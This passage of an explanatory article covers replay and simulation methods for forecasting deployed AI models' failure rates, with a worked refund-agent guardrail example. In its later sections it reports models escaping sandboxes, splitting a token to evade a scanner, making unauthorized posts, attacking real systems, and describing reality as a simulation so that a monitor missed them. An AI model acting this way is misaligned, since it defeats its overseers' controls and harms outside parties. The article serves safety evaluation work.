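| Stating facts the model's reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase no one could have inferred from the old rate. But the score gives the most weight to common failures, and the poor forecast for invented facts cancelled the gain from this prediction almost exactly. Without the invented facts category, the simulation would have had the better total score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives in that category, but a poor forecast isn't a valid reason to exclude it.

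Williams and colleagues give two reasons for the result. GPT-5.4 fails about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so the old rate is already a good prediction there, and the simulation adds its own bias. The simulation was closer than the old rate to GPT-5.4's actual rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less.

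#### What the summary figures hide

Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's figures give a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecasting error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. For GPT-5.4, using the old rates as the forecast also gives a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

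The two forecasts differ more in their large errors. The old rates were off by more than a factor of two for seven categories, and the simulation for five. But the simulation's worst error was a factor of 21, compared with about five for the old rates. All five of the simulation's large errors were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates for a company deciding whether a model is safe.

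#### When the forecasts were made

Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the replay and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the real rates. After looking, they found that they had entered the old rate for invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was. They had also miscalculated the forecasts from hard prompts.

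| Forecasts | p-value against the old rates | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, with the improved replay | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April 20, after correcting the mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release did not beat either baseline at the usual 0.05 significance level. The final comparison with hard prompts just meets that threshold, but the researchers don't treat it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

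Shorter accounts omit most of this. OpenAI's post describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts simply as pre-registered. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% but not the failure to beat the old rates.

### Separating replay errors from changes in use

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the live product or because people use the new model differently. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release, a replay they write as 5.4 → 5.4.

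Suppose the forecast for some failure is 20 per 100,000, the replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 15, and the real rate is 30. The rates of 15 and 30 involve the same model and the same mix of conversations, so the twofold difference must come from the replay environment. The rates of 20 and 15 come from the same environment with different prefixes, so the change in use accounts for that difference, a factor of 1.33. The two errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5.

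In the real data, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because a company can improve its replay but can't control what users ask. But the result comes from two similar models released a few months apart, and a model with major new abilities could change how people use it much more.

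The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. In a sample of about 200,000 replies, those rates correspond to roughly three cases and 70, so chance can't explain the gap. Williams and colleagues suspect that most environment errors arose because the replay generated replies with different software from the live product. They have since fixed this, but it would take another release to find out how much the forecasts improve.

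Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit for new misbehavior works. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers show that their audit would have found it before release. They already knew about it when they ran this test, and they call the result limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behavior. The later forecast for GPT-5.4 shows that finding a failure is easier than measuring it.

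The researchers audited real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of failure. From about 700,000 conversations, they conclude with 95% confidence that no new kind occurred more often than about 3 times per 100,000. This conclusion assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times. The second assumption is strong, and only one known example supports it.

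Failure rates also changed from week to week while the same model was in use. In the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest sampling only the most recent conversations. OpenAI changed the models' instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

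A chat reply needs little outside information, but one turn of a coding agent can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model make those calls on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' outputs. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5 continued each run from the employee's last message, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

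They gave the simulator four aids.

| Aid | How it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | The simulator can repeat the recorded result of an identical call, including errors such as a lost connection | It helps less when the new model takes a different path |
| The code as it stood at the time | The simulator can execute commands that don't need outside systems and return real results | It contains nothing about outside systems |
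| A database of calls and replies from other runs | The simulator can see what a tool's replies usually look like | A typical reply may be wrong for this call |
| Read-only access to network services | The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned | The service may have changed since the run |

To measure realism, the researchers asked a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, to tell a run's real ending from a simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is close to chance. In the comparison OpenAI reports for GPT-5.5's release, the judge picked the real run 52.5% of the time.

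A realistic reply can still be wrong. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay $240 and the simulator replies "refund confirmed", when the real payment system would have rejected the payment as a duplicate. Both replies look normal, so the judge has no basis for flagging either. But after a rejection, the agent might try another payment method, which the simulated run would never show. A score near 50% may also partly reflect a weak judge. The low score without the aids shows that the judge can detect a poor simulation, but not that it can detect a well-written false reply.

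Comparing failure rates is a better test because the simulation is meant to predict them. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding runs with simulated tools, its rates of misbehavior were close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the margin of error. This doesn't test a new model that makes tool calls the old one never made, and the paper gives only a forecast for GPT-5.5.

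OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5 and estimated that the new model would misbehave slightly more often than GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly always in minor ways. For example, GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, or changed code when the employee had only asked a question. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, each model reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4.

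These figures depend on the monitor that reads the runs. On 21 real runs that OpenAI had labeled as level 3, the monitor assigned level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed one category at a time from the monitor's instructions to imitate an unknown failure. The monitor would still have given 95% of level 3 cases at least level 2, but it would have given fewer than half of them level 3. Since people mainly review cases at levels 3 and 4, they could miss a serious new kind of failure. OpenAI is working on further checks for unusual cases at the lower levels.

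OpenAI has continued to use the method on newer models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the consultancy Futurum Group, reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

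### Whether the model recognizes a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, and OpenAI notes that such detection has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Replayed conversations should be harder to identify as tests because real people wrote the requests.

To check this, Williams and colleagues compared real conversations with GPT-5.2, replays in which the same model regenerated the last reply, and several conventional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete record and judged whether it came from a test. Other monitors checked the model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test and for what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

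| Source | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming against overseers | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.89% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

The judge mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

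The replayed conversations clearly look more like real use than the conventional tests do. But the judge considered one record at a time, so a model might still be able to tell a replay from a real conversation if it saw both. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue from another model's replies, and a difference in style might reveal that the conversation is a replay.

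The rate may also be higher than the 5% average in the conversations that matter most. A request for help with a crime may look more like a test than a request for a recipe does, and a change in the model's behavior there would distort the forecast. The aggregate rates don't show whether this happens.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains about a million chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the models' failure rates in the replays with their failure rates in real use.

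Forecasts from WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would be right in 50%. So conversations two or three years old can give a rough idea of which failures are common, but they are a weak guide to small differences between models.

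Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When the graders worked without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the analysis with more models and found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0. But for concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled. A grader that sees only a confident answer can't easily tell that the model had doubts.

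Predictions from WildChat were worst for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other categories. That figure must be based on a different kind of average from the 3.6 above, because these six make up most of the eight misalignment categories. WildChat's conversations are a poor match for an agent's work. About 67% of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

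Public conversations allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their private logs with each other. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

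This agreement is hard to interpret because Petri looks for serious failures, while most WildChat conversations are ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also affects serious failures, or that common mistakes may largely determine both rankings. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. They got almost the same ranking with a different judge, OpenAI's o3, but it may share that preference.

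### Failures too rare to appear

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in n replayed conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of appearing in 100,000 | In 1 million | In 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Once in 1 million | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Once in 10 million | 1% | 10% | 63% |

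A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. If a product handled 100 million conversations a month, its users would encounter that failure about ten times a month. The team would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and the grader would also have to recognize it.

If a failure doesn't appear in 1 million replies, its real rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Even above that limit, a forecast may depend on very few cases. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000, or two or three replies in a sample of 200,000, and the real rate was 4.6 per 100,000.

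Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are more likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a dangerous mistake happens once in 10 million conversations, but only when a user asks about mixing medicines, which 1% of users do. Within that group, the rate is 1 in 100,000, so replaying 1 million of those conversations should produce about ten cases. Dividing the measured rate by 100 gives the rate for all conversations. OpenAI has described a method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth testing.

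This works only if the team has some idea of where the failures are. If one of those medicine mistakes happens in a conversation about gardening, the team won't find it by replaying more questions about medicine. Old conversations may also not trigger failures linked to a new ability. For example, if the refund agent can now send bank transfers, past customers won't have asked for one. So OpenAI still uses hard prompts and deliberate attacks alongside the simulation, which can test situations that no user has yet brought to the model.

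## Fitting replay into testing before release

Verdict replay takes minutes and puts no customer at risk, whereas a live trial takes weeks and its failures affect customers. It makes sense to run the quicker, safer tests first and expose customers to a change only after it has passed them. The invented example below follows one change to the refund agent's guardrail through that sequence.

### One rule, from proposal to release

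The guardrail currently checks only the size of a refund. The team also wants it to block any refund on an order delivered more than 30 days ago, give the agent the reason, and let the agent try something else.

| Stage | What sends the change back |
|---|---|
| State the change and the limits | Nobody can name a result that would stop the release |
| Check the log | A field is missing, or the old rule doesn't reproduce its recorded verdicts |
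| Compare verdicts | The new rule refuses too many proper refunds |
| Run incident tests | Any test fails |
| Run branches | Late payments could exceed the limit |
| Shadow mode | Refusals are far from the forecast, or the rule can't reach a verdict |
| Release to a small share | Ten late payments in the first 500 runs, or a missed limit at the end |
| Compare forecast with outcome | The error is large enough to have changed the decision |

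The team sets its limits before it looks at any results. The agent may make late payments, in cash or store credit, in at most 1% of runs, down from 3% now. At least 98% of the refunds owed to customers must still go through. If the evidence can't settle whether the change meets these limits, Zhao and colleagues recommend that the team name the further evidence it needs.

The log holds 10,000 runs from the past two weeks. The team sets aside the newest 2,000 and works with the other 8,000, which contain 240 late refunds and 2,000 proper ones. Every run includes the dates, and the old rule gives the same verdicts in replay as it did originally.

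The first draft of the rule refuses 300 refunds, of which 240 are late. In the other 60, the customer complained in time but the agent waited for photographs until after day 30. Refusing those 60 means approving only 97% of the 2,000 proper refunds, so the team revises the rule. The second draft counts the days up to the customer's first message and refuses only the 240. It also passes the incident tests, which are cut-point tests built from past failures such as the $240 refund. The team adds invented requests from day 30 and day 31 to check the boundary.

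The log doesn't record what the agent would do after a refusal, so the team starts a branch run from each of the 240 refusals. In 96 of these branches, the agent gives the customer the full price as store credit, which the guardrail doesn't check. These late payments occur in 1.2% of the 8,000 runs, so the team revises the change again. The third draft covers store credit. After repeating the earlier stages, the team finds late payments in 24 branches, or 0.3% of runs. The team then opens the 2,000 locked runs, where the rule refuses 64 refunds and 9 branches end in a late payment. That is 0.45% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 0.9%.

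Next the team runs the new rule in shadow mode, where the old rule still decides on live proposals and the software only records what the new one would have decided. Like verdict replay, shadow mode can't show how the agent would respond to a refusal, so the team counts only the first refusal in each run. But it does test the rule inside the live system. Over a week and 5,000 runs, the rule would have refused 165 refunds, close to the 160 the team expected. For 2% of proposals, though, the courier's system didn't return the delivery date in time, so the rule reached no verdict. Replay hadn't revealed this problem because the date always came from the log. The team decides to send such refunds to a person, then repeats the shadow week.

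The team then enforces the rule for a random 10% of customers. It selects customers instead of runs so that a customer who is refused can't get the old rule by asking again. The other 90% serve as a comparison group over the same weeks.

The small share produces about 500 runs a week. If the forecast of 0.45% is right, one week would contain two or three late payments, but even two would be consistent with a rate as high as 1.4%, so the team plans for four weeks. It can stop much sooner if the rule fails badly, because ten or more late payments in the first 500 runs would occur only about 3% of the time if the true rate were 1%.

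| Measure | Forecast | Result in 2,000 live runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a refusal | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Runs with a late payment | 0.45% | 0.55% |
| Proper refunds that went through | 100% | 99.4% |
| Refused customers who asked for a person | No forecast | 40% |

The 11 late payments put the upper limit just under 1%, so the rule passes narrowly. Nobody had forecast the requests to speak to a person, because the branch runs ended with the agent's note and had no customer to answer it. If the shop doesn't have the staff to handle those requests, it may have to roll back the change even though the change met both limits. Otherwise the team raises the share in steps.

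If late payments had come to 2%, the team would need to find the cause before relying on replay to test the next change. The team could replay the new version on that version's own live runs, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.4, to check whether the replay was faulty or customers' requests had changed.

### When the change is a prompt or a model

| | Changed guardrail | Edited prompt | New model |
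|---|---|---|---|
| Start with | Verdicts on the whole log | Recorded decisions, resampled under both prompts | Failure rates in replies to recent conversations |
| Then | Incident tests | Decisions from past incidents, resampled many times | Hard prompts and deliberate attacks |
| Where the log gives out | Branch runs from each changed verdict | Whole runs from the first step | Whole runs with simulated customers |
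| Before a general release | Shadow mode, then a small share | A small share | Limited access, then a small share |

A prompt edit has no verdicts to compare, and it can change the run from the first step. Resampling recorded decisions can still rule out a bad edit with little compute, but it can make a good one look more effective than it is. Anthropic tested the effect of a reminder's position while investigating a run in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked systems outside its task. When a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing the model read, it stopped at once in 90% of re-runs. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the decision, it stopped in 40%. Likewise, a sentence inserted just before a recorded refund may work better than the same sentence at the top of the prompt, many steps earlier.

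Shadow mode is also less useful for testing a prompt change. Each decision needs an extra model call, and the result covers only the next action, because the team can't let the shadow agent carry out what it proposes.

When the change is a new model, replayed runs usually diverge from the log so early that the team needs complete new runs sooner. The team also needs a way to switch back to the old model if a rare failure appears only after release.

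### A screen with simulated customers

A recorded customer can't answer a message that the old agent never sent, so some teams also simulate the customer. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this. The bank tested an agent that handles card deliveries in Brazil, then a successor that covers more kinds of card request.

A simulator called Snowglobe creates new conversations instead of replaying old ones. It invents customers with different goals and writing styles, and each customer responds to what the agent has just written. Old conversations can help set the mix of topics and styles.

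The simulator also answers calls to any tool that reads or changes customer data, making up a result in the right format that agrees with earlier results in the conversation. Read-only tools that don't use customer data, such as a search of help pages, may stay live. The screen can therefore detect that an agent calls the wrong tool, but not that the bank's own software would reject the call or make the wrong change.

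Generating a batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes on average. The screen caught failed tool calls, a model set-up that lacked the software for reading them, and revisions that made the agent worse. The baseline version of the newer agent unnecessarily transferred 22.4% of simulated conversations to a person. Three revisions raised this rate to between 28.8% and 34.0%, and a fourth lowered it to 16.0%.

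Alcobaça and colleagues report that each version of the newer agent took 4.4 days to develop, compared with 21.2 days for the older one. Simulation probably doesn't account for all of the difference, since the newer agent started with the older one's prompts and tools.

#### How the screen compared with real use

To test the simulator, the researchers graded 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations with each of four released versions of the older agent. The table shows the average failure rate over five checks.

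| Version | Real conversations | Simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The simulation identified the best and worst versions and swapped the two in between. Alcobaça and colleagues call the correlation of 0.74 high, but with only four versions, a random order would match the real one at least this well one time in six. The simulation also exaggerated the drop from version 1 to version 2, which was about 3 points in real use and 22 points in simulation. A simpler simulator, built from two prompted language models, ranked the best version last.

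The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones, with a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19. Real customers may therefore give an agent much less information.

Nubank followed the screen with two live tests. In one, the share of sessions completed without the customer asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the newer agent than with the older one. The newer agent's satisfaction score, on a scale from −100 to 100, was 36.7 points higher. But the screen had compared versions of the newer agent with each other, so this test doesn't show that the screen led to the right choice of version.

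The other test stayed closer to the choice made in screening. Nubank ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 set-ups and chose an open Qwen model as a candidate to replace GPT-5.2. The Qwen model left 22.6% of conversations incomplete, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.2, but it failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4%. The team revised the prompt to reduce these failures. In the live test, the share of sessions completed without a request for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no detectable change in satisfaction.

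The screen had therefore found a good candidate. The paper reports no live tests of rejected candidates, so it can't show how many of those were good. Two of its authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

### Re-running incidents before restoring access

After an agent causes an incident, a team can recreate the situation and check whether the new safeguards prevent a repeat. OpenAI did this in 2026 before restoring employees' access to a model that works alone for long periods.

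OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives examples of why the company had paused access. In one, the model had instructions to post results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could also post them on GitHub. In another, it split a login token into two pieces to get past a scanner.

OpenAI improved the model's training and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. It then replayed "a small set" of the internal environments where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

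OpenAI doesn't say how many environments it replayed, how many actions the safeguards caught, or whether it used the original model or the retrained one. In a footnote, it warns that the model may not try the same action again, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. A re-run without an incident may therefore mean only that the model didn't try the action. Control runs with the old safeguards would show how often the model still tries it.

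The severity ratings also need care. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill. It did no damage because it timed out.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, through a test environment mistakenly left connected to the internet. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) lists changes the company made before resuming them, including a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no escapes from its sandbox software, but found configuration errors that models had used.

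In that post, Anthropic mentions resampling the incidents only as part of an investigation then still in progress. It doesn't say that it re-ran them before resuming the evaluations. It later published the results, including a test of whether auto mode, the Claude Code guardrail, would have stopped three of the incidents.

| Model in the incident | Recorded actions that auto mode would have blocked | What the model did after a block, in a few re-runs |
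|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried a similar action and met another block |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Usually stopped attacking the real target |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

The last row shows why the team needs both columns. The internal model rarely resisted a block, but auto mode would have blocked so few of its actions that Anthropic doesn't assume it would have prevented the harm.

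The replay also exposed a weakness in a monitor that reviews runs after they finish. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and ran the monitor again, it flagged about half of the actions.

Anthropic also tried newer models at the same decision points. They usually chose less harmful actions, with one exception, but each model took only a single turn, continuing an attack that another model had begun. Anthropic considers that weak evidence and built new simulated tasks as well. On one of these tasks, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

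A company can also restart training in stages without a past incident to replay. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* quotes OpenAI's plan to keep its largest training run on hold while it validated its safeguards in smaller runs.

### What goes wrong when the loop repeats

Each time the refund team edits its rule and replays the same log, the rule fits those runs a little better. Suppose the team tries 20 drafts that all have a true late-payment rate of 1%, and measures each on 2,000 runs. If the errors are independent, the best draft will typically appear to have a rate of about 0.6%. Nubank's best revision carries a similar risk, because Nubank's team used simulated examples to improve the prompt and then scored it in the same simulator.

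Locking away recent runs guards against this, as long as nobody uses them to edit the rule. Once the team reads the failures in those runs and writes a fix, the runs become part of the working set, and the team has to lock away new ones. The team also gives up data that it could have used to write the rule. With only 2,000 locked runs, its estimate was too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 0.3% from one of 0.8%.

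A growing set of incident tests can also make an agent look safer than it is, because the tests cover only failures that someone has already noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that it had not anticipated its incidents in testing. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Incident tests are still worth having, since OpenAI found that improvements on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behavior in use.

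A team can look for other failures by having outsiders try attacks that the rule's authors haven't seen, as Anthropic did with Apollo Research, but skilled attackers are expensive.

Logs also go out of date. OpenAI says major product changes, new tools, world events and seasons can change how people use a model. Recent logs help, but two weeks of runs from October don't include Christmas returns. The team can keep an older set for seasonal and rare cases, as long as it doesn't use that set to estimate current rates.

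After the release, the log comes from a stricter rule, so the shop can't use it to decide whether to loosen the rule again. The shop could keep a small random group of customers under the old rule, but it would then knowingly pay some late refunds.

A change in the grader can look like a change in the agent. Suppose a change to the agent reduces late payments from 1.0% to 0.9% of runs, while an update to the grading model raises the share of late payments it detects from 80% to 95%. The measured rate rises from 0.80% to about 0.86%, and the team may reject a change that helped.

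Freezing the grader, as Williams and colleagues did, prevents this, but a provider may withdraw the grading model. If the team has to change the grader, it should grade the old runs again with the new one. Alcobaça and colleagues similarly require any grader added to their simulations to score the baseline too. Grading everything twice costs more, and people still need to check a sample in case both graders make the same mistake.

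### Decisions the new version would have made differently

The verdict replay gives the refund team a list of 240 customers whose refunds the new rule would have refused. The shop could ask for the money back, but the shop made the mistake, and collecting small sums could cost more than it recovers. The shop may reasonably let those payments stand unless there was fraud.

Customers whom the agent wrongly denied a refund have a stronger claim, because the shop still has their money. They don't appear on the list because the guardrail checks proposed refunds, and the agent never proposed one for them. To look for them, the team can resample the agent's refusals with a corrected prompt and have people read the cases where the answer changes.

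A changed answer doesn't prove that the old one was wrong. If a new model refunds a customer in 55 of 100 samples, the team learns how the model behaves but not whether the shop owed the refund. To determine that, someone should compare the original record with the shop's policy at the time. If the agent misapplied that policy, the shop should correct the decision. If the shop has since made its policy more generous, it can choose whether to apply the new terms to old cases.

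A person should approve any correction, because the agent could pay someone twice if it reran the whole case. The team should record the correction as a new entry, because editing the old log would destroy the evidence of the original mistake. The team also needs to start before the records are due to be deleted.

One search of the records may not find every case. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, it discovered transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

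Some actions can't be reversed even when a company finds them quickly. An OpenAI model made an unauthorized GitHub post describing a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people in the same public contest had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.
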